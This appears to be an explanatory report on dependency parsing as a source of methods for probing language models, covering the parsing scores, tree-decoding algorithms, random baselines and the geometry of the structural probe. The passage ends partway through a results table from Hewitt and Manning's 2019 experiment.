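# Dependency parsing as a source of methods for probing neural networks

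## Dependency trees, hidden states and probes

Dependency parsing is the computer analysis of a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The links form a tree. Modern versions of the idea draw on the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, whose main work appeared in 1959, and the first dependency parsers came out of machine translation research at the RAND Corporation. Since 2018 researchers have applied the same procedure to language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text and are normally trained without parse trees. The researchers compute a tree from numbers inside the network and check how closely it resembles the one a linguist would draw.

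Much work has followed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models), covers 337 articles. These articles show some trends but do not yet provide a general picture.

### The tree

John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) uses the example sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In a dependency tree, every word but one is a dependent, which means it attaches to exactly one other word, its governor. The one word without a governor is the root. Most of the literature calls the governor the "head", but this report uses that word for attention heads, which are parts of a neural network.

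In the chef sentence, the root is "was". It governs its subject, "chef", and "out", which opens the phrase "out of food". "Out" governs "of", and "of" governs "food". "Chef" governs its article and "ran", the verb of the relative clause. "Ran" governs its subject, "who", and "to". "To" governs "store", and "store" governs the second "the". The tree has ten edges for eleven words. Each edge can carry a label that names the grammatical relation, such as subject, object or determiner.

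In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a dependency tree by three conditions: a single root has no incoming edge, every other word has exactly one incoming edge, and a unique path leads from the root to each word. These conditions rule out cycles and disconnected words, so exactly one path connects any two words, ignoring edge direction.

The number of edges on that path is the tree distance between the two words. From "chef" to "was" it is 1. From "store" to "was" it is 4, because the path runs through "to", "ran" and "chef". Linear distance, the number of positions between two words in the sentence, gives the opposite ranking, because "store" is next to "was" and "chef" is six positions away. A reader who used only linear distance would conclude that the store had run out of food, and the sentence does contain the unbroken string "the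 store was out of food".

This matters for predicting text. After the chef sentence, the text is much more likely to continue with the chef buying ingredients and returning to the restaurant than with him finding the shelves empty and trying another store. Verb forms also depend on the tree. If "store" becomes "stores", the verb is still "was", because it agrees with "chef", one edge away in the tree, and not with the plural noun beside it. A network that predicts words well might therefore learn something like the tree, but this hypothesis needs testing.

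The distances between all pairs of words in a dependency tree determine the tree except for the direction of its edges. Joining every pair at distance 1 recovers the edges. Each word's depth (its distance from the root) then gives their direction, because the deeper of two joined words is the dependent.

Most English trees are also projective. An edge is projective if you can get from its governor to every word between its two ends by following edges from governor to dependent. A tree is projective if all its edges are, and it can then be drawn above the sentence without any lines crossing. The tree for the chef sentence is projective. Jurafsky and Martin give the counterexample "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late". The relative clause depends on "flight", but "this morning" stands between them and depends on "canceled", so two lines must cross. Non-projective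 trees are more common in languages with freer word order, and a method that can build only projective trees will get them wrong.

### Treebanks and their conventions

Researchers evaluate a computed tree by comparing it with a correct one, called the gold tree. Gold trees come from a treebank, a corpus of sentences that people have annotated with parse trees. Most work on language models uses the Penn Treebank or Universal Dependencies. The Penn Treebank is an English corpus, and the part most used for parsing consists of *Wall Street Journal* text. Its original annotation divides sentences into nested phrases, which software converts into dependency trees by rule. Universal Dependencies is an open community project with almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages, all annotated with the same set of 37 relations.

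Jurafsky and Martin point out that dependency trees converted by rule from phrase-structure trees are always projective, so they are incorrect for non-projective sentences like the one about JetBlue.

The schemes also differ on which word governs which. In the tree above, the preposition "to" governs "store" and the verb "was" governs the clause. Universal Dependencies generally links content words directly and attaches function words to them. In "Bill is from California", an example from *cop*, the Universal Dependencies guideline on linking verbs, "California" governs both "is" and "from". Applied to the chef sentence, this rule makes a word in the phrase "out of food" the root instead of "was". The distance from "chef" to "was" then rises to 2. The distance from "store" to "was" stays at 4, because the path loses "to" but gains the new root.

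Both trees are valid, but a computed tree that matches one scheme perfectly will lose points against the other, so a score always measures agreement with a particular convention. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, the paper behind the blog post, give this as one reason for working with distances. The choice of governor for prepositional phrases, noun phrases and auxiliary verbs is somewhat arbitrary, and two schemes that differ on it can still roughly agree on the overall structure.

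### Three scores

Parsing researchers measure agreement with the gold tree word by word. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right governor. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share that receive both the right governor and the right label. Researchers studying language models often use the more lenient undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of gold edges that appear in the computed tree, regardless of direction or label.

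Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the first two with the sentence "Book me the flight through Houston", for which the predicted tree has two errors.

| Word | Gold governor and label | Predicted governor and label |
|---|---|---|
| Book | none (root) | none (root) |
| me | Book, indirect object | flight, subject |
| the | flight, determiner | flight, determiner |
| flight | Book, object | Book, clausal complement |
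| through | Houston, case marker | Houston, case marker |
| Houston | flight, nominal modifier | flight, nominal modifier |

Five of the six words have the right governor, so UAS is 5/6. "Flight" has the right governor but the wrong label, so LAS is 4/6. UUAS covers only edges between words, which excludes the root edge. The gold tree has five such edges, and the prediction contains all but the one between "Book" and "me", so UUAS is 4/5.

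The measures can differ much more than this. If a method found all five edges but took "flight" for the root, its UUAS would be perfect but its UAS would be 4/6, because "flight" should have a governor and "Book" should not. A high UUAS therefore does not show that the method can tell governor from dependent.

A UUAS should also be compared with a baseline that uses no grammar, rather than with zero. Joining each word of the chef sentence to its right-hand neighbour recovers seven of the ten gold edges. It misses the edges from "chef" to "ran", "to" to "store" and "chef" to "was", and wrongly links "store" to "was" in place of the last one. Many grammatical links in English are short, so any method that favours neighbouring words benefits.

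### Inside the language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (subwords). Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that GPT-3, for instance, receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics". Treebanks annotate whole words, so researchers have to match tokens to words. Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of a word's pieces, and most later work does the same.

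The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. BERT-large, a model trained to fill in masked words and used in much of this research, has 24 layers, and each of its hidden states has 1,024 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

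Information passes between positions through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. Each head gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on, and tokens with higher weights contribute more to its update. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. For a given sentence, each head produces a square table of weights with a row and a column for every token.

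BERT has access to the whole sentence, while GPT-type models predict the next word and can use only the words before it. A GPT-type model therefore computes its hidden state for "chef" without access to "was", and can represent the connection between the two words only once it reaches "was".

### Probes

A hidden state has no grammatical labels. To find out whether its 1,024 numbers encode, say, a word's part of speech, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the property from the hidden state. They run annotated sentences through the language model and store the hidden states of one layer along with the correct answers. They then train the probe on these pairs, keeping the language model frozen, and test it on sentences it has not seen.

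*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* treats a probe's success on new sentences as evidence that the hidden states encode the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract, which is a narrower claim than that the model has learned the property. The result therefore depends on the kind of probe. A probe that can only stretch, rotate and project vectors has to find the property more or less laid out in them. A large neural network trained on thousands of parse trees may work out much of the grammar for itself from the identity and order of the words, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network would almost certainly recover trees more accurately than their very simple probe, but they wanted to test a strict hypothesis about how the vectors are arranged, which a better parser would not have done.

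Millière calls probing "fundamentally correlational" because a property that a probe extracts from a hidden state may play no part in the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers have to alter the hidden states and check whether the predictions change. A probe's failure to find a property is also hard to interpret, because a different kind of function might have found it.

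### From pairwise scores to a tree

Part of speech belongs to single words, and an ordinary classifier can predict it. A tree belongs to the whole sentence, which is where parsing comes in. The methods for reading trees out of language models differ a great deal in detail, but they share a procedure:

1. Obtain a score for each pair of words from the model's internal numbers or from its predictions.
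2. Decode a tree from the scores, that is, choose the set of edges that connects all the words without a cycle and has the best total.
3. Compare the tree with a gold tree or, where no gold tree exists, describe its shape.

For the chef sentence, scoring produces 55 numbers, one for each pair of its eleven words, or 110 if the two directions of a pair get separate scores. Decoding then keeps ten edges that form a tree. This step is needed because the scores alone rarely form one. If each word were joined to its highest-scoring partner, some words might end up in a closed loop, cut off from the rest of the sentence.

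In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) took hidden states from layer 16 of BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained a structural probe on 11,827 sentences from an English Universal Dependencies treebank. The probe is a linear map that brings the distances between word vectors close to the distances between words in the dependency tree. For each test sentence, they computed the distance between every two words and built the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They counted a gold edge as found if it appeared in that tree. Because they scored each edge separately, they could examine which kinds of edge the probe tends to miss, which an average over the whole corpus would hide.

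The pairwise scoring and the decoding both come from graph-based dependency parsing, one of the two main families of parsing methods. The other family, transition-based parsing, moves through the sentence from left to right and decides at each step whether to link two words or wait. A graph-based parser considers all possible edges together. It treats the score of a tree as the sum of the scores of its edges,

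Score(tree) = Σ Score(edge), summed over the edges in the tree,

and looks for the tree with the highest sum. Such a tree, which reaches every word and contains no cycle, is a spanning tree of the graph of all possible edges.

Because decoding is separate from scoring, it works the same way on any table of numbers. In a parser, the numbers come from a network trained on a treebank to score correct edges highly. Researchers who study language models instead use distances between hidden states, attention weights, or the change in a prediction when they mask a word. A parser scores "chef" as governor of "ran" separately from "ran" as governor of "chef", but the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. A tree built from distances alone therefore has undirected edges, and UUAS is the only one of the three scores that applies to it.

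## How a tree is built from pairwise scores

The words of an n-word sentence can be joined into an undirected tree in nⁿ⁻² ways, which for the eleven words of the chef sentence is 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. Choosing a root multiplies this by eleven. Trying every tree would be slow at this length and infeasible at thirty words, so researchers use algorithms that find the best tree without listing the others. Three of these algorithms recur in research on language models.

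| Algorithm | Input | Output | Steps for n words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prim | one score per pair of words | best undirected tree | about n² |
| Chu-Liu/Edmonds | one score per direction, plus a root score for each word | best directed tree | n³ in the simple version, n² in the fastest |
| Eisner | the same as for Chu-Liu/Edmonds | best directed tree that is projective | n³ |

McDonald, Pereira and colleagues (2005), in *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms*, treat parsing as a spanning-tree problem. They start with the graph of all possible edges between words and add an artificial node, the dummy root, with an edge to each word, so that the real root also has a governor. The best parse is the highest-scoring spanning tree that starts from the dummy root.

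Their worked example is "John saw Mary", with these scores:

| Governor | John | saw | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| dummy root | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| John | – | 20 | 3 |
| saw | 30 | – | 30 |
| Mary | 11 | 0 | – |

### Prim's algorithm

Prim's algorithm, published in 1957, needs a single score for each pair of words. The table has one for each direction, so we add the two together and leave out the dummy root. "John" and "saw" then score 50, "saw" and "Mary" 30, and "John" and "Mary" 14.

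The algorithm starts from any word, say "Mary", and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge between a word in the tree and a word outside it. The best edge from "Mary" leads to "saw", with a score of 30. The best edge to "John" then starts at "saw", with a score of 50 against 14 from "Mary", and adding it completes the tree. Every new edge brings in a new word, so no cycle can form.

This greedy procedure always finds a tree with the highest possible total score. Suppose the best tree left out the highest-scoring edge between the words already connected and the rest. Adding that edge would create a loop, which would have to cross between the two groups over a second edge that scores no higher. Replacing the second edge with the first would give a tree that scores at least as high.

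With distances instead of scores, the algorithm takes the shortest edge at each step. It only compares edges, so the tree depends on the order of the distances, not their values. For example, Hewitt and Manning train their probe on squared distances, but the unsquared distances would yield the same tree.

### The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm

Prim's method can fail to find the best tree when edges have a direction. Suppose the score from the dummy root to "Mary" were 11 instead of 9. The method would start at the dummy root and always take the best available edge, going to "Mary" (11), then "John" (11), then "saw" (20), for a total of 42, whereas the best tree scores 70.

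The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which Chu and Liu published in 1965 and Edmonds in 1967, begins with the words instead. On the original scores it works like this:

1. Give each word its best governor. "John" gets "saw" (30), "saw" gets "John" (20) and "Mary" gets "saw" (30). The total is 80, and no tree can beat it, because every word needs exactly one governor. If the result were a tree, the algorithm would stop here. But "John" and "saw" govern each other, and nothing connects them to the root.
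2. Contract the cycle, which means treating "John" and "saw" as one node. An edge that enters this node breaks the cycle at the word where it arrives, so its new score includes the part of the cycle that survives. Entering from the root at "saw" keeps the edge from "saw" to "John" and scores 10 + 30 = 40. Entering at "John" keeps the other edge and scores 9 + 20 = 29. The algorithm keeps the 40. By the same calculation, the best edge from "Mary" into the cycle scores 31. The best edge from the cycle to "Mary" scores 30.
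3. Repeat the first step on the smaller graph. The contracted node gets the root as its governor (40 against 31), and "Mary" gets the contracted node (30 against 9). This is a tree.
4. Expand the node again. The edge worth 40 stood for root to "saw" and "saw" to "John", and the edge worth 30 came from "saw".

The resulting tree has "saw" as the root and "John" and "Mary" as its dependents, and its total score is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70. To make the whole a tree, the algorithm had to give "saw" a governor that scores ten points less than its best one. In longer sentences the smaller graph may contain a new cycle, which the algorithm contracts in turn. It makes at most n contractions of about n² steps each, and Tarjan's 1977 version reduces the total from n³ to n².

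Unlike Prim's algorithm, this one adds the scores, so their size matters. A parser that assigns probabilities to edges normally uses their logarithms, because the tree with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product of probabilities. Adding the probabilities themselves can select a different tree. For example, edges with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 have a higher sum than two edges with probability 0.5, but a lower product.

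The procedure allows the dummy root to govern more than one word, which most annotation schemes forbid. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) reports that, on average across 63 Universal Dependencies treebanks, 1.80% of a leading parser's trees broke this rule. The rate was 6.21% for languages with fewer than a thousand training sentences, and 24% for Kurmanji, which had twenty. Enforcing the rule changed the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) by less than a hundredth of a percent, so a parser can score well and still produce malformed trees.

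One remedy is to run the algorithm once for each possible root and keep the best result, which multiplies the running time by n. *Please Mind the Root* adapts a faster method by Gabow and Tarjan. It starts from the unrestricted tree and removes surplus root edges one at a time, always choosing the edge whose removal lowers the tree's score least and contracting any cycle that appears.

### Eisner's algorithm

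The tree for "John saw Mary" is projective, but the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm doesn't guarantee projectivity. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) explains that projectivity is slightly stricter than the absence of crossing edges, because an edge can pass over the root without crossing another edge. Adding a dummy root before the first word makes the two conditions equivalent, because the link from the dummy root to the root would cross any such edge.

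*Three New Probabilistic Models for Dependency Parsing* (Eisner, 1996) gives an algorithm that searches only projective trees. It finds the best analyses of short stretches of a sentence and joins them into longer ones. Stretches that are joined overlap in one word, and only the two end words of each stretch can still take part in new links. Three positions are therefore enough to describe a join, so the number of combinations grows as n³ for a sentence of n words. The more obvious method, storing the best tree for every stretch and every possible top word, takes n⁵ combinations because each join involves three boundaries and two top words.

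In the example, the algorithm first links "saw" to "John" within the stretch "John saw" (30) and "saw" to "Mary" within "saw Mary" (30). It then joins "John saw" to the still unlinked stretch from the dummy root to "John". This is allowed because the shared word, "John", has a governor in exactly one of the two stretches. The algorithm can then link the outer ends of the joined stretch, so it adds the edge from the root to "saw" (10), for a total of 40. Joining "saw Mary" at "saw" brings the total to 70. The algorithm cannot add an outer link if either end word already has a governor, which rules out cycles and double governors. Links cannot cross because each new link spans a finished stretch.

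Eisner's algorithm considers fewer trees than Chu-Liu/Edmonds but is slower than the fastest version of it, though the difference hardly matters for single sentences on a modern computer. It matters more whether the restriction to projective trees suits the language. McDonald and colleagues tested both kinds of parser on Czech, using a treebank in which 23% of the sentences contain a non-projective edge. The spanning-tree parser found the right governor for 84.4% of words, against 83.3% for their earlier projective parser. On the sentences with a non-projective edge, the gap was wider, at 81.5% against 74.8%. On English trees converted by rule, which are all projective, the projective parser was more accurate, at 90.9% against 90.2%. The parsers were also trained differently, so the decoder may not account for the whole gap. Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig report that almost 75% of the sentences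 in one Ancient Greek treebank, which includes poetry, are non-projective. A projective decoder would get at least one edge wrong in each of them.

As described here, all three algorithms score each edge independently, so they can produce a well-formed tree that makes no grammatical sense. In Eisner's example, "the price of the stock fell", the word "stock" may score higher as a dependent of "fell" than as a dependent of "of", because stocks often fall. The verb then has two subjects and the preposition has no object. Eisner's algorithm can consider a word's closer dependents when scoring a new one, but McDonald and colleagues note that scoring larger pieces of a tree makes the unrestricted search intractable.

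### Trees from random scores

A decoder returns a tree for any table of numbers, even random ones. Getting a tree from a language model's scores is therefore not evidence that the model represents one, unless the decoded tree agrees with the gold tree.

Some agreement arises by chance, and it is easy to work out how much. Suppose a procedure picks one of the possible undirected trees on n words at random, each with the same probability. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of words, and every tree contains n−1 of them. The procedure favours no pair, so each pair has the same probability of being an edge:

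(n−1) ÷ [n(n−1)/2] = 2/n.

Each gold edge therefore has a 2/n chance of appearing in the random tree, so the expected UUAS is also 2/n, whatever the shape of the gold tree. For the chef sentence it is 2/11, or 18%, which is fewer than two of the ten edges. Running Prim's algorithm on independent random scores gives the same expectation because every pair of words is equally likely to be joined, even though some trees are more likely than others.

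Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, ran this test on translations of the same thousand sentences in 20 languages. The English sentences average 17.73 words, so the formula gives about 11%, and the random trees scored 10%. For Finnish, which averages 12.47 words per sentence, the figures are 16% and 15%. For Japanese, which averages 24.73, both are 8%.

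Linking each word to its neighbour is a much stronger baseline. This chain scored between 42% (English and German) and 58% (Arabic and Korean) on the same sentences, and 49% on *Wall Street Journal* text. A random tree would reach 49% only in sentences of about four words. A method that scores 45% on the newspaper text is therefore far above chance but still worse than a rule that uses no grammar. Hoover and colleagues also generated random trees whose edges had the same lengths as the gold ones. These scored 37%, so correct lengths alone, without knowledge of which words belong together, account for a good part of the chain's score.

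### Choices that move the score

The choice of decoder alone can raise a score. Hoover and colleagues decoded the same pairwise scores with Prim's algorithm and with Eisner's. Their language-model scores measure how much revealing one word raises the model's probability for another. They compared these with scores from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. The table shows UUAS on the *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

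| Source of the scores | Any tree (Prim) | Projective trees only (Eisner) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 9% | 22% |
| Word2Vec | 27% | 39% |
| XLNet-large | 36% | 41% |
| BERT-base | 44% | 46% |

Requiring trees to be projective, meaning that no edges cross, more than doubles the score of trees built from random scores. Projective trees contain more links between neighbouring words, and many gold edges are of this kind. The share of gold edges that the random trees recovered rose from 10% to 34% for edges between neighbours, but only from 9% to 10% for longer edges. A study that decodes with Eisner's algorithm therefore needs a random baseline decoded the same way. Otherwise the language model gets credit for up to 13 points that random scores would also have gained.

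The treatment of negative scores also matters. A negative score here means that revealing one word makes the other less likely, and Hoover and colleagues normally let such pairs count against a tree. When they ignored the sign, so that any strong influence counted as a link, BERT-base rose from 44% to 48% with Prim's algorithm. They left this out of their main results because they saw no clear reason to link words that make each other less likely.

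Prim's algorithm requires a symmetric table of scores, but many tables are not symmetric. Hoover and colleagues made theirs symmetric by adding the scores for the two directions. They got very similar results when they used the score for only one direction or the larger of the two. This may not hold for attention weights, where the two directions can differ a great deal.

Supplying the correct root makes a directed search easier. If the algorithm were given "saw" as the root of "John saw Mary", it would not assign "saw" a governor, and the cycle would never arise. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) start from the gold root when they decode attention weights, and they acknowledge that this may improve their results slightly. Supplying the root makes no difference to Prim's algorithm, which finds the same tree from any starting word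 unless there are ties.

How subwords are merged can also matter. A study that starts from a table of weights can't average the vectors of a word's pieces, so it has to combine rows and columns. Htut and colleagues add them. The attention weights of a single token sum to 1, so the row of a word in three pieces sums to 3. Words that the tokenizer splits therefore enter the decoder with larger scores. Hoover and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of a word's pieces, each given the ones before it, to get a probability for the whole word.

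Some tokens have no natural place in the tree. BERT adds markers at the beginning and end of its input, and Htut and colleagues remove them so that only attention between words counts. Punctuation marks do appear in treebanks, but Hewitt and Manning follow the usual practice of ignoring them in the score. Ignoring them can change the result, since the best attention head that Htut and colleagues found in BERT recovered only about 40% of the edges to punctuation marks. Removing punctuation after decoding, rather than before, can also leave two words unconnected if they were connected only through a comma.

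### When decoding is unnecessary

If the distances were exact, no search would be needed, since the edges would be the pairs of words at distance 1. A probe's distances are only approximate. Some gold edges may have a predicted distance of 0.7 and others 1.6, so a fixed cut-off could leave words unconnected or create loops. Prim's algorithm can recover a perfect tree even from quite inaccurate distances, because it avoids a wrong edge as long as the predicted distance between those two words is greater than that of every gold edge on the path between them. In the chef sentence, "store" and "was" are four edges apart. If their predicted distance were only 2.5, the algorithm would still not link them, provided that each of the four edges had a predicted distance below 2.5.

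A directed search is also unnecessary when the scores rule out cycles. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combine predicted distances with predicted depths. An edge from a shallower word to a deeper one scores minus the distance, and the reverse edge scores minus infinity. The dummy root has a single edge, to the shallowest word, so there can be only one root. They pass these scores to the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, but no cycle can form because every permitted edge leads to a deeper word. The algorithm therefore stops after its first step, which attaches each word to the shallower word with the smallest predicted distance from it. The same shortcut works when edges may run only from earlier items to later ones.

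Researchers studying particular relations, such as subjects or objects, may not need a tree. Htut and colleagues also tried linking each word to the one that receives its highest attention weight, whether or not the links formed a tree. They compared several versions of BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer on more data. RoBERTa did worst with these free links on fourteen of the fifteen relations they list, including subjects and objects. But it did best on all four relations they report for spanning trees built from the same weights (subjects, objects, adverbs and adjectives).

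## The structural probe: tree distance as vector distance

The structural probe scores each pair of words by measuring the distance between their hidden states. Hewitt and Manning designed it to test the hypothesis that some linear transformation of the hidden states makes the distances between vectors encode the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls this the syntax distance hypothesis.

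The hypothesis includes a transformation because a hidden state encodes a great deal besides grammar, so two words can be far apart in the full space for reasons unrelated to grammar. The following made-up example uses three words from the chef sentence and, to keep the arithmetic small, gives each word a hidden state h of only three numbers. The transformation B drops the last number.

| Word | h | Bh |
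|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| store | (1, √3, 5) | (1, √3) |

In the original space, "store" is closer to "was" than "chef" is, with squared distances of 4 and 26. After the transformation, the squared distances are 1 between "chef" and "was", 3 between "chef" and "store", and 4 between "store" and "was". Each equals the number of edges between the two words in the dependency tree.

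### The distance probe

A real hidden state has m numbers (1,024 in BERT-large). B is a matrix with k rows and m columns, so it turns h into a vector Bh of k numbers. For words i and j, the probe predicts the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors:

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The entries of B are the probe's only parameters. The same B has to work for every sentence, and the probe gets information about the words and their order only from the hidden states.

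To find B, Hewitt and Manning minimise the difference between predicted and true distances over a treebank. With d_T for tree distance and |s| for the number of words in sentence s, the loss is

L(B) = Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

The inner sum covers every pair of words in the sentence. If the tree distance from "store" to "was" is 4 and the probe predicts 2.5, that pair adds 1.5 to the sum. The loss uses absolute errors, so an error of 3 counts three times as much as an error of 1. With squared errors, it would count nine times as much. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the loss. A forty-word sentence has sixteen times as many pairs as a ten-word one, but after the division each sentence contributes roughly its average error per pair.

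In a sentence of twenty words, only 19 of the 190 word pairs are edges, and the loss gives the other 171 the same weight as those 19. B therefore has to place "store" seven edges from "food" as well as one edge from "to". This makes the test stricter than asking which word governs which, since the vectors must also encode how close each word is to every other word in the tree. It also means training doesn't directly optimize UUAS, which depends only on which pairs end up as edges.

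Hewitt and Manning train a separate B for each layer of each model, with at most 40 passes through the training sentences. They decode each test sentence by taking the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances.

### The depth probe

You can't tell from distances which end of an edge is the governor, so Hewitt and Manning train another matrix to predict each word's depth. The prediction is the squared length of the transformed vector itself, ‖Bhᵢ‖², and the loss is the absolute difference from the true depth, averaged over the words of the sentence. If the probe succeeds, the root lies near the origin of the transformed space and deeper words lie further out. In the made-up example above, the squared lengths are 0 for "was", 1 for "chef" and 4 for "store", which are their depths in the tree.

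*Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, a lecture by Zhou (2026), uses the example "The cat chases the mouse". The root, "chases", has depth 0, "cat" and "mouse" have depth 1, and the two articles have depth 2. The edge between "mouse" and its article therefore runs from "mouse", the shallower word, to the article. In a correct tree, the two ends of an edge differ in depth by exactly one, but the probe only needs to get their order right.

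Distance and depth together give a directed tree without labels. As Zhou points out, this isn't enough to distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, each noun is one edge from the verb and at depth 1, and nothing marks which is the subject and which is the object. Later probes add labels for these relations.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance between vectors consistently matched tree distance better than ordinary distance did, though ordinary distance seems the more natural choice. They left the reason as an open question, suggesting that it might have to do with how the loss behaves during training. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained geometrically that the nodes of any tree can be placed so that the squared Euclidean distances between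 them equal their tree distances, but that almost no tree allows this with ordinary Euclidean distance.

The word "chef" and its three neighbours in the tree, "the", "ran" and "was", are enough to show the problem. Each neighbour is one edge from "chef", and any two neighbours are two edges apart. If the Euclidean distances between their vectors matched these numbers, the distance from "ran" to "was" would equal the distance from "ran" to "chef" plus the distance from "chef" to "was". This is possible only if "chef" lies on the straight line between the other two, and since both are at distance 1 from it, it must be the midpoint. By the same reasoning, "chef" is the midpoint between "ran" and "the". But one endpoint and the midpoint determine the other endpoint, so "was" and "the" must be at the same point, and the distance between them would be 0 instead of 2.

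Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the argument holds for any number of them. PAIR, a Google research group, explains in a companion note that any branching tree contains this pattern of a centre and three neighbours. Only chains, in which no word has more than two neighbours, can match ordinary distances exactly.

With squared distances, the same four words fit into three dimensions. "Chef" can go at (0, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 0, 0), "ran" at (0, 1, 0) and "was" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "chef" to each neighbour is then 1, and the squared distance between any two of its neighbours is 1 + 1 = 2, by Pythagoras' theorem.

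The construction works for any tree. Give every edge its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and place the root at the origin. Then place each word one unit from its governor in the direction of the edge between them. In part of the chef sentence, with e₁ to e₅ as the directions, this gives the following positions:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| was | 0 |
| chef | e₁ |
| ran | e₁ + e₂ |
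| to | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ |
| store | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ |
| who | e₁ + e₂ + e₅ |

Subtracting the position of "who" from that of "store" cancels the shared part, e₁ + e₂, and leaves e₃ + e₄ − e₅. These are three unit steps at right angles, so the squared distance between the two words is 3. The path from "store" to "who" also has three edges, through "to" and "ran". For any two words, the edges they share on the way to the root cancel, and each edge on the path between them adds 1 to the squared distance. Each word's squared distance from the origin is its depth, so this arrangement would satisfy both probes.

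Coenen and colleagues call it a Pythagorean embedding. A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions, or ten for the chef sentence. The distances between points fix the embedding's shape, so any two such embeddings of the same tree differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection.

The square is also the lowest power that works for every tree. If the distance raised to the power 1.5 had to equal the number of edges, a central word's neighbours would still lie at distance 1 from it, but they would have to be about 1.59 from each other instead of 1.41. The angles between them, measured at the central word, would then exceed 90 degrees. Only a few directions can all be that far apart, so a word could have four neighbours but not five. Coenen and colleagues prove that for any power below 2, a tree cannot be embedded if one of its words has too many neighbours. Powers above 2 also work for every tree,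 but they know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

A network wouldn't need a separate direction for every edge, because in a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If each word's vector were its governor's vector plus a random step of length 1, squared distances would approximately match tree distances. A network could build these vectors edge by edge, without first working out the whole tree. That makes this arrangement plausible in a language model, but it isn't evidence that language models build it this way.

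The theorem doesn't explain the more surprising part of the finding. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), a reviewer objected that the theorem covers one tree at a time. The probe uses one matrix for all sentences, including sentences that combine the same words in different ways. Squared distance can represent any tree, but it takes an experiment to find out whether one linear map finds such representations in a model's hidden states.

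Coenen and colleagues also measured how far BERT departs from an exact embedding, in which every edge would have length 1. They applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared edge lengths for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2, for relations such as adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for relations such as passive auxiliaries. Prepositions tended to be closer than expected to the words they relate to. PAIR suggests that the differences may come from something other than syntax, such as the number of words between the two ends of an edge, or that BERT may represent a tree whose edges have different weights. A weighted tree can also be embedded so that squared distances match tree distances exactly, but its edges have unequal lengths.

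### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme. They examined the English models BERT-base (12 layers), BERT-large (24 layers), and ELMo. ELMo is an older model that processes the sentence word by word in both directions, using recurrent networks (LSTMs) instead of attention. Its layer 0 gives each word a vector based only on the word's spelling.

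Hewitt and Manning needed baselines that contain information useful to a parser but can't parse on their own. One used no vectors and linked each word to the next. Another applied the probe to ELMo's layer 0, which has no information about context or word order. A third replaced each word's vector with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, halving the weight for each additional word of distance. The last passed the layer-0 vectors through an LSTM layer the same size as ELMo's but with random weights.

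Besides UUAS, they measured how well the predicted distances preserve the order of the true ones, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. For each word, they compared its predicted and true distances to the other words in the sentence. They averaged the results over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, to get the distance correlation, or DSpr. True distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and predictions of 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4 would give a perfect correlation, since only the order counts. Unlike UUAS, DSpr also reflects the pairs of words that aren't joined by an edge. The corresponding measure for depth compares the predicted and true orders of the words from shallowest to deepest.

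| Source of the vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
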